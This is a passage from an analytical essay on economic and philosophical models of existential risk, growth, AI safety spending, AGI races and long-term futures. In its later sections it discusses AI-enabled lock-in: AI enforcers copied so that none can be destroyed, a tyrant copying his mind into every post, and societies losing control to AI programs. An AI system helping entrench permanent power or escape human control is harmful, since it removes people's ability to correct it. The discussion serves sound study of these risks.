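δ·A^α·x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky activities. The constant δ sets the overall level of danger, α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how much giving up consumption reduces the danger.

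Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, as in the main simulation. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead consume only as much as before, x, their consumption as a fraction of what they could consume, falls to a half. That divides the doubled hazard rate by four, leaving it at half its old level. So people can become safer without consuming less if they spend enough of their new wealth on safety. This is possible whenever β is greater than α.

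Whether they want to spend that much depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so there is a limit to how much welfare can rise, however much people consume. A rich society would then lose little welfare by giving up some consumption to avoid the much larger loss if everyone died.

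The government spends on safety until giving up another 1 per cent of consumption would lower welfare as much as the added safety would raise it. With γ at 1.5, giving up that 1 per cent lowers welfare half as much once consumption has quadrupled. Meanwhile, the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The government therefore keeps buying safety until the hazard rate has halved too. Because consumption keeps growing exponentially, the hazard rate keeps falling exponentially, and the total hazard over all time is finite.

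Long-run survival in the model requires γ to be above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the value of the future grows only slowly, and the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level, because people always have something worthwhile to buy instead of more safety.

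Long-run survival in the model depends on the value of γ, which economists have not settled. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economists' estimates above 1. But if each doubling of income adds about the same amount to life satisfaction, as Stevenson and Wolfers found, then γ equals 1 and the model's society does not survive. Satisfaction surveys may be a poor guide to how people would trade money for safety, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says the data are consistent with societies putting more weight on safety as they grow richer.

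### A 65 per cent chance of survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when two superpowers could first have fought a nuclear war. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year and γ is 1.5. They chose the level of danger so that the hazard rate is now about 0.1 per cent a year, the figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. The rate keeps rising until about the middle of this century, when the government starts to give up consumption for safety, and then slowly declines, a pattern called the existential risk Kuznets curve. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent.

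If technology leapt ahead by ten years overnight, humanity would skip a decade of danger. The total hazard would fall by 0.011, and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. The benefit would come late, however, and on the same figures the risk over the first fifteen years would be about 2.1 per cent instead of 1.7, because people would be using more dangerous technology before they had begun to spend on safety.

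The gain is also small. A 65 per cent chance of survival corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.43, so a policy that made every future year 3 per cent less dangerous would raise that chance slightly more than an instant decade of progress would. Even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about the direction of the effect, general acceleration looks like a weak way to improve the odds.

In the simulation, the government spends nothing on safety for the first hundred years and then starts suddenly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this obvious flaw and say a small change to the formula would make the start gradual without affecting the long run. In the long run, only about 0.8 percentage points of each year's 2 per cent growth reach consumers, and the rest goes to safety. Growth makes people safer in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, so they warn against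 using their work to oppose regulation. They mention Andreessen's manifesto as an example of a view their work does not support.

### When safety keeps its own timetable

The result can reverse if safety does not respond to wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which policies and protective tools improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technological progress. The danger from any given technology falls as (1 + t)⁻², while technology grows as (1 + t)^k. The hazard rate is their product, (1 + t)^(k−2).

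If k is 0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5). The total over all time is 2, so the chance of survival is exp(−2), or about 14 per cent. The units are arbitrary, so this figure is not a forecast. If people speed technology up so that k is 1.2, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.8). It still falls every year, but too slowly for the total to be finite, so the chance of survival is zero. In this example, faster progress rules out long-run survival because it lets technology get further ahead of the institutions that make it safe.

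This is von Neumann's fear in mathematical form. The result is different with Ogburn's kind of lag, in which each new technology waits a set time for its law. Suppose ten inventions each add 0.01 per cent a year to the hazard rate for fifty years, until a law makes them safe. Each adds 0.5 per cent to the total hazard, and all ten add 5 per cent, whether they arrive over a century or within a decade. Speed makes no difference here because each invention gets its own law after fifty years. If the same officials had to deal with the inventions one at a time, faster progress would make the later ones wait longer and so raise the total hazard.

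Whether faster progress helps depends on what determines how quickly institutions respond. The historical evidence is mixed. Advances in chemistry helped companies replace CFCs fairly quickly, but the United States took decades to limit leaded petrol, even as it grew much richer.

### Having a technology and introducing it

The danger discussed so far comes from having a technology, such as a stock of nuclear missiles that someone might launch in any year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "state risk". They use "transition risk" for the danger of introducing something new, such as the unexpectedly powerful Castle Bravo test or each draw from Bostrom's urn.

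Faster progress alone does not reduce transition risk. In a 2016 paper, the economist Charles Jones compared risky research to Russian roulette. If each new technology is one pull of the trigger, the chance of surviving six pulls is the same whether they take a minute or an hour. Only stopping reduces the risk, so permanent stagnation is the safest course if all risk is transition risk, although it is fatal with state risk.

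Going faster could also make each pull more dangerous, for example because researchers have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. Most real technologies probably involve both kinds of risk, so there may be a best speed. Suppose humanity has to make progress that would take 100 years at normal speed. Existing technology adds 0.1 per cent a year to the hazard rate. Introducing new technology adds 0.025 per cent a year at normal speed, and this amount quadruples each time the speed doubles.

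| Speed | Years needed | Hazard rate per year | Total hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 | 0.106% | 0.21 | 81% |
| Normal | 100 | 0.125% | 0.125 | 88% |
| Double | 50 | 0.2% | 0.10 | 90% |
| Four times | 25 | 0.5% | 0.125 | 88% |
| Eight times | 12.5 | 1.7% | 0.21 | 81% |

In this made-up case, doubling the speed is best, and going eight times as fast is as bad as slowing down by half.

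The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 23 December 2025) gives this trade-off more prominence. It says that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, people can have both more consumption and more safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, transition risk can make the safest rate finite, but that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is more guarded than the 2024 conclusion because it allows that progress can be too fast. 2PM nevertheless tells executives that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure", which does not follow. A safest rate above zero is a reason not to stop progress permanently, but it doesn't show whether progress is now too slow or too fast.

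A temporary delay improves the odds of survival if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other risks that build up in the meantime. Suppose a new AI system carries a one-off existential risk of 5 per cent, and would end all other existential risks as soon as it worked. If those other risks amount to 0.1 per cent a year, each year of delay lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI to below 4.9 per cent. If the other risks were 1 per cent a year, the risk from AI would have to fall below about 4 per cent. Amodei believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger from AI. If he is right, the delay would easily be worthwhile at the hazard rate Trammell and Aschenbrenner use.

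Policy may also respond to speed. In the 2024 model, a faster pace makes each year more dangerous, so the government has a reason to be stricter. Suppose that doubling the pace would quadruple the yearly hazard if policy stayed the same. With the simulation's values for β and γ, the government tightens policy so much that the yearly hazard rises by only about a third. Since people spend half as long at each level of technology, the total hazard over a brief acceleration falls by about a third.

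Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that this depends on precautions that cover many dangers at once. Testing sewage for new diseases, for example, works equally well no matter how many laboratories are running experiments, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They say other plausible models would probably give a different answer.

### How much risk is AI worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk people should accept for the sake of growth. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. The 1 per cent risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent, so it is worth the risk.

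As people grow richer, they value each year of life more highly. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the cost then equals the gain. If γ is 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, using the AI costs 12 per cent of consumption from the start, so they should never turn it on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3.

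Jones also works out the largest one-off risk that would be worth taking to get AI at all.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of death, because extra money soon adds little to people's lives. The high γ that makes survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model therefore also makes people unwilling to risk their lives for growth.

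Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose their value as extra consumption does. In Jones's model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people would accept a risk of extinction of more than one in four to get it. In a version that gives future people much more weight, and in which AI also brings infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent because every later generation would live longer too.

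That conclusion depends on Jones's questionable assumption that without AI the death rate would never improve. If slower research could eventually produce the same medicines, refusing the gamble would only delay them, and the delay would matter little beside a very long future. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though he notes that many would disagree.

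### What safety is worth, and what people spend

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

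How much people should spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This counts only people now alive. Giving equal weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent.

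Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The conclusion that people should spend something is therefore fairly robust, but the amount depends heavily on how well safety research works, for which Jones has no direct evidence.

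Actual spending is far below these levels. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work funded mainly for other reasons. But even a thousand times as much would have been only about 0.1 per cent of output.

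This gap is awkward for the Kuznets curve, which relies on governments spending the right amount on safety. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest one reason for the gap. People who think the world may end soon have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. The risk of extinction makes people more impatient than the ordinary risk of dying does, because parents can partly make up for their own deaths by leaving children behind, but extinction would kill the children too. The government in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model already accounts for the chance that the future never comes, and it still eventually spends enough on safety. Impatience alone therefore does not rule out their curve, although it raises the hazard rate in the meantime.

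### Nobody is in charge

The government in the model acts for everyone, and no such government exists. The researcher Carl Shulman objected to an early draft that Aschenbrenner posted online as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). He argued that existential risk comes mainly from conflict, failed bargaining and harm that people impose on others, rather than from being too poor to afford safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) likewise expect the Kuznets curve to hold only if people coordinate well enough.

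As a rough calculation, suppose ten equal countries share the world of the simulation, and each chooses its own precautions and counts only the harm to its own people. Each then has a tenth of the proper incentive to be careful. They eventually grow rich enough to act, but the hazard rate starts to fall about 80 years later than in the original simulation, and from a peak about five times as high. The chance of survival drops from 65 per cent to roughly 10 per cent.

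A ten-year leap in technology would still raise these countries' chance of survival, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point. An agreement to act as one would raise it by about 55 points. Shulman's objection therefore suggests that growth matters much less than cooperation, but it doesn't show that faster growth is harmful.

Racing is worse than ordinary free riding because it gives people a reason to cut back on safety to go faster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything people can. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. With enough competitors, firms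 race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

A simple example shows why they would. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs each of two firms 200, and otherwise earns its maker 100. A firm that builds it alone can expect to lose 80, so if its rival stays out, it should stay out too. But if the rival builds it, a firm that stays out can expect to lose 120, while one that races, with an even chance of winning, can expect to lose 100. Each firm races because it expects the other to, and both would be better off if neither did.

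In this example, neither firm wants to break an agreement that it trusts the other to keep, so good monitoring might be enough. In a race that rewards the winner, the agreement would also need penalties for firms that break it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help under some conditions. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on the number of firms.

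Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply to objections of this kind that slowing technology reduces the total risk only if policy fails severely enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards, and they call for more research on how policy fails. But their case for faster progress in general does not cover racing firms, which speed up one dangerous technology without speeding up everyone else's defences.

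### Can money buy safety?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that existential risk will follow a Kuznets curve. According to a *Summary* of his paper "High Risk, Low Reward", he considers the curve the best argument for a time of perils. In the version of the model he criticises, risk comes from consumption, so a rich society could reduce it by consuming less of what is dangerous. But Thorstad thinks the worst risks come from the growth of technology itself. For example, a laboratory that engineers a deadly germ may add almost nothing to what people consume, and buying less would not protect them from it.

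*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, part of an online series on the model, defends the model's link between risk and production. It argues that ideas on paper do no direct damage, and that a civilisation that knew how to make nuclear weapons but never built any would be fairly safe from them. This argument is reasonable where production is large and visible, but weaker if a few people can build the dangerous thing cheaply once they know how, as with Nielsen's recipes for ruin.

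Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids the criticism, because advancing technology now raises the hazard rate directly, however much people consume. This answers Thorstad's objection about where the risk comes from, but they still assume that β is greater than α, which means people can always reduce the danger by spending all their new wealth on safety. If each doubling of technology multiplied the hazard rate by eight instead of two, the hazard rate would still double even if people kept their consumption constant and spent everything else on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to nothing, and that neither faster nor slower growth would help.

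Thorstad asks what justifies expecting the hazard rate to decline if technology drives the risk and is advancing quickly. The best available answer is that spending has reduced many older dangers, such as smallpox, car crashes and dirty air. In each case, people could try a remedy, count the deaths and improve it. People would have to fund much of their protection against an existential catastrophe without such feedback, so past success is weaker evidence that further spending on safety will work.

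## What each view implies for the long-term future

Whether the hazard rate ever falls matters little to anyone's chances over the next few decades but enormously over thousands of years. Other disagreements about technology and institutions also matter more over longer periods. People who differ only modestly about how well institutions keep up with technology can expect quite different long-term trajectories (the broad course of civilisation over centuries or longer). Some expect continued improvement, others stagnation, collapse or extinction. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) adds lock-in as a possibility, because he thinks it fairly likely that people will gain the means this century to make particular values or institutions permanent.

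| Who | What they expect or fear | What the forecast depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, Simon | Continued improvement | People find and adopt solutions before the damage is permanent |
| Mokyr, Frey | Stagnation wherever established interests win | Innovators run out of freer places to go |
| Malthus, Meadows, Tainter | Stagnation at a limit, or collapse | New technology and institutions can't keep raising the limit |
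| Von Neumann, Bostrom | Devastation, perhaps extinction | Inventions make mass destruction easy or tempting before governments can prevent it |
| MacAskill | Lock-in | Rulers can use AI to stay in control indefinitely |

Stagnation and collapse are probably temporary, since a stagnant society still has its weapons and a collapsed one may recover and face the same dangers again. Given enough time, civilisation either becomes very safe or ends.

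### How safe is safe enough

If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would survive for about 1,000 years on average and almost certainly for less than 10,000. If the risk started at that level but halved every century, humanity would have about an 87 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely.

In the second case, the total hazard stays low because each century adds half as much as the one before. The rate averages about 0.072 per cent a year in the first century, so those 100 years add 0.072, and the total over all centuries is 0.144.

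The chance of survival depends heavily on how fast the rate falls. If the rate took a thousand years to halve instead of a hundred, the total would be ten times as large and the chance of surviving only 24 per cent. The rate also has to keep falling. If it halved every century but then levelled off at 0.001 per cent a year, humanity could expect to last about 87,000 years. That is much longer than recorded history, but Ord points out that the earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. *What is existential security*, an online guide to his ideas, therefore defines security as a low total risk across all time.

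### What reducing risk today is worth

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that so high a figure can be a reason not to put risk reduction above everything else, though many people would take it as a reason to do so.

His simplest model assumes that every century humanity survives is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect four more centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

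Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in every century, and people halve it for this century only. Their chance of getting through the century rises by 10 percentage points. Getting through is worth five centuries (this one and the four they can then expect), so they gain half a century. If the risk is 2 per cent, their chance rises by only 1 point, but getting through is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. A higher risk makes the reduction larger but the future it protects shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century. Halving a 20 per cent risk in every future century would raise the expected number of centuries from four to nine.

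The result is very different if humanity is in a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it by 2 points. Humanity then has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the second dangerous century, after which it can expect to last another 999. The cut therefore adds 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries, to humanity's expected future. If the later risk is 0.01 per cent, the gain is about 160 centuries. If the later risk stays at 0.1 per cent but the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the gain is only 0.4 centuries, because humanity would probably not reach safety even with the cut.

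Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. She should do almost anything to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend. But if it lasts for a year, she is nearly certain to die and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

Reducing risk today therefore has astronomical value only if the danger soon falls to a very low level. Such a fall is hard to expect if the risk is high because technology is powerful, since future technology will be more powerful still. But risk reduction can be well worth paying for without having astronomical value. Jones, for example, mostly counted only people now alive when estimating how much to spend on AI safety. Thorstad's result affects whether preventing extinction should outweigh all other causes, such as relieving poverty.

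His paper omits perhaps the most common reason for expecting safety, which is that advanced AI might provide it. Readers raised this in comments on the paper's *Summary*. Wei Dai argued that once people have invented nearly everything they can, they could build defences against every known threat and stop worrying about surprises. He put the chance that some threat has no workable defence at perhaps 20 per cent. Another reader, titotal, thought it wishful to expect AI to keep all risks near zero for ever. Wei Dai's argument is a good reason to expect less danger from new inventions, but people who control perfect defences could still use them against one another.

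Settling other planets would help less than it seems. It would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the risk from natural catastrophes this century at only one in 10,000. Thorstad points out that a group able to kill everyone on earth with an engineered germ could probably get it to Mars too.

### Ord's long reflection

Ord's explanation for the danger resembles von Neumann's. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself. In a passage reprinted in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he writes that humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He thinks that unless humanity closes this gap within the next few centuries, it will probably lose its future. But in a Future of Life Institute interview, also titled *The Precipice*, he says he is "really optimistic" about the future "if only we survive".

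He proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, which he calls the "long reflection", and only afterwards try to achieve it. The order makes sense if safety is urgent and the choice of a final goal isn't. A mistake about the goal might be permanent, so it would be worth waiting even for centuries to avoid one.

Thorstad doubts that wisdom will grow fast enough for the first phase. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. But India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people. If either country came to care about everyone, it would have less than seven times as many people to protect, so its reason to reduce risk would grow less than sevenfold. Thorstad thinks safety requires a much larger change. Voters may also reject any government much more patient than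 they are.

The argument about unity is weaker than the one about patience. In the rough calculation with ten countries, giving governments ten times the incentive to be careful raised humanity's chance of survival from about 10 per cent to 65 per cent. However, that calculation assumed that growing wealth would eventually make the world safe, which Thorstad disputes.

The long reflection has practical problems. Somebody would have to stop every country and company from doing anything irreversible, possibly for generations, even though each could gain by moving first. An authority strong enough to stop them might refuse to give up its power when the reflection ended. People might also ignore the conclusions. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. The conclusions of a thousand years of moral thought might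 seem as alien to the people who had asked for them as that explanation would to the priest.

A less demanding version would avoid some of these problems. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a very good future without having decided what that future is. It would face very little existential risk, include many moral outlooks and make major decisions carefully. It would have to prevent the irreversible changes that closed off the most options, but it would not need to halt all irreversible change.

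### Why solving today's problems may not be enough

In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if humanity became safe and ended poverty, war and disease, it could still miss most of what it might have achieved. They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth 10 per cent of the best one humanity could realistically reach if it is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of that best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best one.

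MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most societies since the beginning of farming have treated some people terribly, and that often few people at the time saw anything wrong. A list of the problems that people in such a society recognised would have left out some of the worst. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the same is true now, and give the suffering of farmed animals as an example.

Future societies could make mistakes of the same kind. They might create vast numbers of conscious computer programs and treat them as property. Or they might give the programs full voting rights and soon lose control to them, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important. Often no option is safe on every moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in peace in a restored natural world. Someone who thinks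 more happy lives make the world better would object that this utopia leaves billions of galaxies empty, but someone who values untouched nature might object to settling them.

They next argue that one serious flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. They suggest that value may work like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth. Its average score is 0.74, but the product is only about 0.07. If each of the five factors is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the product averages about 0.03, and about one future in a thousand scores close to 0.5 or higher.

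This whole argument depends on multiplying the scores instead of adding them. Multiplying is reasonable for some pairs of factors. If nobody is happy, for instance, having more people doesn't help. It is less convincing for others, since a free, happy and peaceful world would surely not be nearly worthless just because everyone lived in much the same way.

The argument also depends on how much a civilization's size matters. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a utopia confined to one solar system achieves almost none of the possible value. But anyone who believes this must also think that a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the premise.

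Someone could instead hold that value has an upper limit, which a good society might come close to without filling the universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most versions of this view are demanding too. If good and bad things are counted separately, and the value of the good things reaches its limit, even a tiny share of terrible things in a vast civilisation could cancel it out.

In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a person gives equal weight to three theories. Two put common-sense utopia at 80 per cent of the best future, and the third, which sets no upper limit on value, puts it at almost nothing. The simple average is 53 per cent, so she could consider the utopia mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that this average assumes the best future is equally important on all three theories, and they think it should count for more on the theory without an upper limit.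 They admit that such comparisons are very difficult, so uncertainty about the theories does not settle how good the utopia would be. Their case is therefore good evidence that a future could go badly wrong without its inhabitants noticing, but much weaker evidence that a world most people would love to live in is worth a small fraction of the best one. Moorhouse warns, in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, that it would be a mistake to think of such worlds as hollow because they score a tiny percentage.

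### Would people come to agree on what is good?

A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for the ones that can. If people came to agree on what makes a future good, they could aim for one too.

Optimists can point out that many societies have turned against slavery and accepted equal rights for women. People with very different beliefs already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Much of their remaining disagreement is about facts, such as whether legalising euthanasia would lead to abuse, and better science or AI advisers could help resolve it. People who became immensely rich might also run out of things to buy for themselves and spend more on others.

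MacAskill and Moorhouse find these arguments too weak to make agreement likely. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on pursuing them while disagreeing about what they are for. The disagreement would begin to matter once everyone had plenty of both. One group might want to fill the future with bliss and another with knowledge and achievement. The further each group pursued its aim, the more their preferred futures might differ, just as two people walking in different directions from the same spot get farther apart.

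Past progress may also be a poor guide to the future, since anyone who judges history by modern values will find that it has moved towards them. Abolition might not have happened when it did, and many later reforms came about because mistreated people organised and protested, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do. Great wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes but give away about $50 billion.

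Their main argument against convergence is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that few people would want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions and reason in different ways have no single view to converge on. This is persuasive if agreement has to be exact. But rough agreement would be enough if a wide range of futures were nearly as good as the best, so the objection is only as strong as the argument in "No Easy Eutopia" that the range is narrow.

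They see more hope in compromise. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, each group would get nearly everything it wanted. But people who can bargain can also make threats. If groups used 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, and a given amount of resources could do a hundred times as much harm as good, the harm would outweigh all the good done with the other 99 per cent.

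MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that if humanity survives, it could expect to achieve less than 1 per cent of the value it might. He now puts the figure at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because compromise is possible. Both estimates are personal judgements, and someone who rejected his view of size could reasonably choose a far higher figure.

### How rules could become permanent

Rulers have often tried and failed to control the long-term future, because they died, their heirs chose differently, their subjects rebelled or their neighbours invaded. MacAskill argues that new technology could remove each of these obstacles.

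MacAskill imagines a country or alliance that dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution. It builds police and military machines that obey the system, and it stores copies of the system in many places so that nobody can destroy them all. From time to time, officials reload the original to check that later versions have not drifted from their purpose. He says this would be like calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

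Permanent enforcement could preserve good rules. Two countries could enforce a treaty with an AI system that both had inspected. This would solve the problem that Barrett sees in the Kyoto and Paris agreements. A lasting ban on engineered plagues could do more for human survival than any amount of economic growth. But a tyrant could use the same methods. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to copy his mind and fill every post in the government, army and police with the copies. A later dictator might not need secret police if technology made it possible to design new people who were content with the regime.

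Even a good constitution can preserve the mistakes of its time. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and forbade amendments to that clause. The clause expired after twenty years, but a permanent enforcer would have applied it for ever.

A government wouldn't need permanent control at the start to last indefinitely. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first ten years and uses that time to strengthen its hold. If its chance of falling is then 5 per cent over the next twenty years, 2.5 per cent over the forty after that, and so on, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. This is the mathematics of a falling hazard rate, so the conditions that would let humanity last for millions of years could do the same for a dictatorship.

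MacAskill's scenario requires AI systems that keep the goals people give them, which developers can't yet guarantee. It also requires a dominant power or a stable balance between several, and political history gives little reason to expect either to last. But earlier rulers were mostly defeated by practical obstacles, so their failures are only weak evidence about rulers who no longer faced those obstacles.

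### Which priorities follow

People who accept Simon's or Crawford's account have good reason to put growth first. Growth greatly helps people alive now and in the next few generations, especially in poor countries. It helps people in the distant future less, because a discovery that arrives ten years early makes little difference to people living ten thousand years later, unless it changes whether they exist.

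Ord would put reducing existential risk first. MacAskill thinks improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter about as much. To illustrate, he supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that a typical surviving future is worth 10 per cent of the best one. Removing all risk would add 2 per cent of the best future's value (20 per cent of 10 per cent), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90 per cent).

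This comparison relies heavily on the assumption that a typical surviving future is worth 10 per cent of the best one. If it were worth 80 per cent, each achievement would add 16 per cent. MacAskill does not rank improving the distant future above preventing a catastrophe, because he accepts that improvement may be much harder.

People who think the main problem is power or failed cooperation will naturally prioritize reforming institutions. Many reforms would also serve other goals. For example, a treaty that controls biological weapons protects people today as well as future generations. But a reform that makes the world safer by creating a powerful central authority also makes lock-in easier.

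MacAskill therefore recommends keeping options open. He wants to delay large claims to resources in space, slow any sudden acceleration in AI, and prevent anyone from using AI to seize power. He also suggests making new global institutions explicitly temporary, so that people have to decide again whether to keep them. But good rules would also expire, as New START's limits on nuclear weapons did.

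Waiting also closes off some options. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements, such as one to share power after AI becomes far more capable than people, are feasible only if governments work on them beforehand. While countries don't know which of them will lead, they all have a reason to accept such an agreement, but once one is far ahead, it has much less to gain by sharing.
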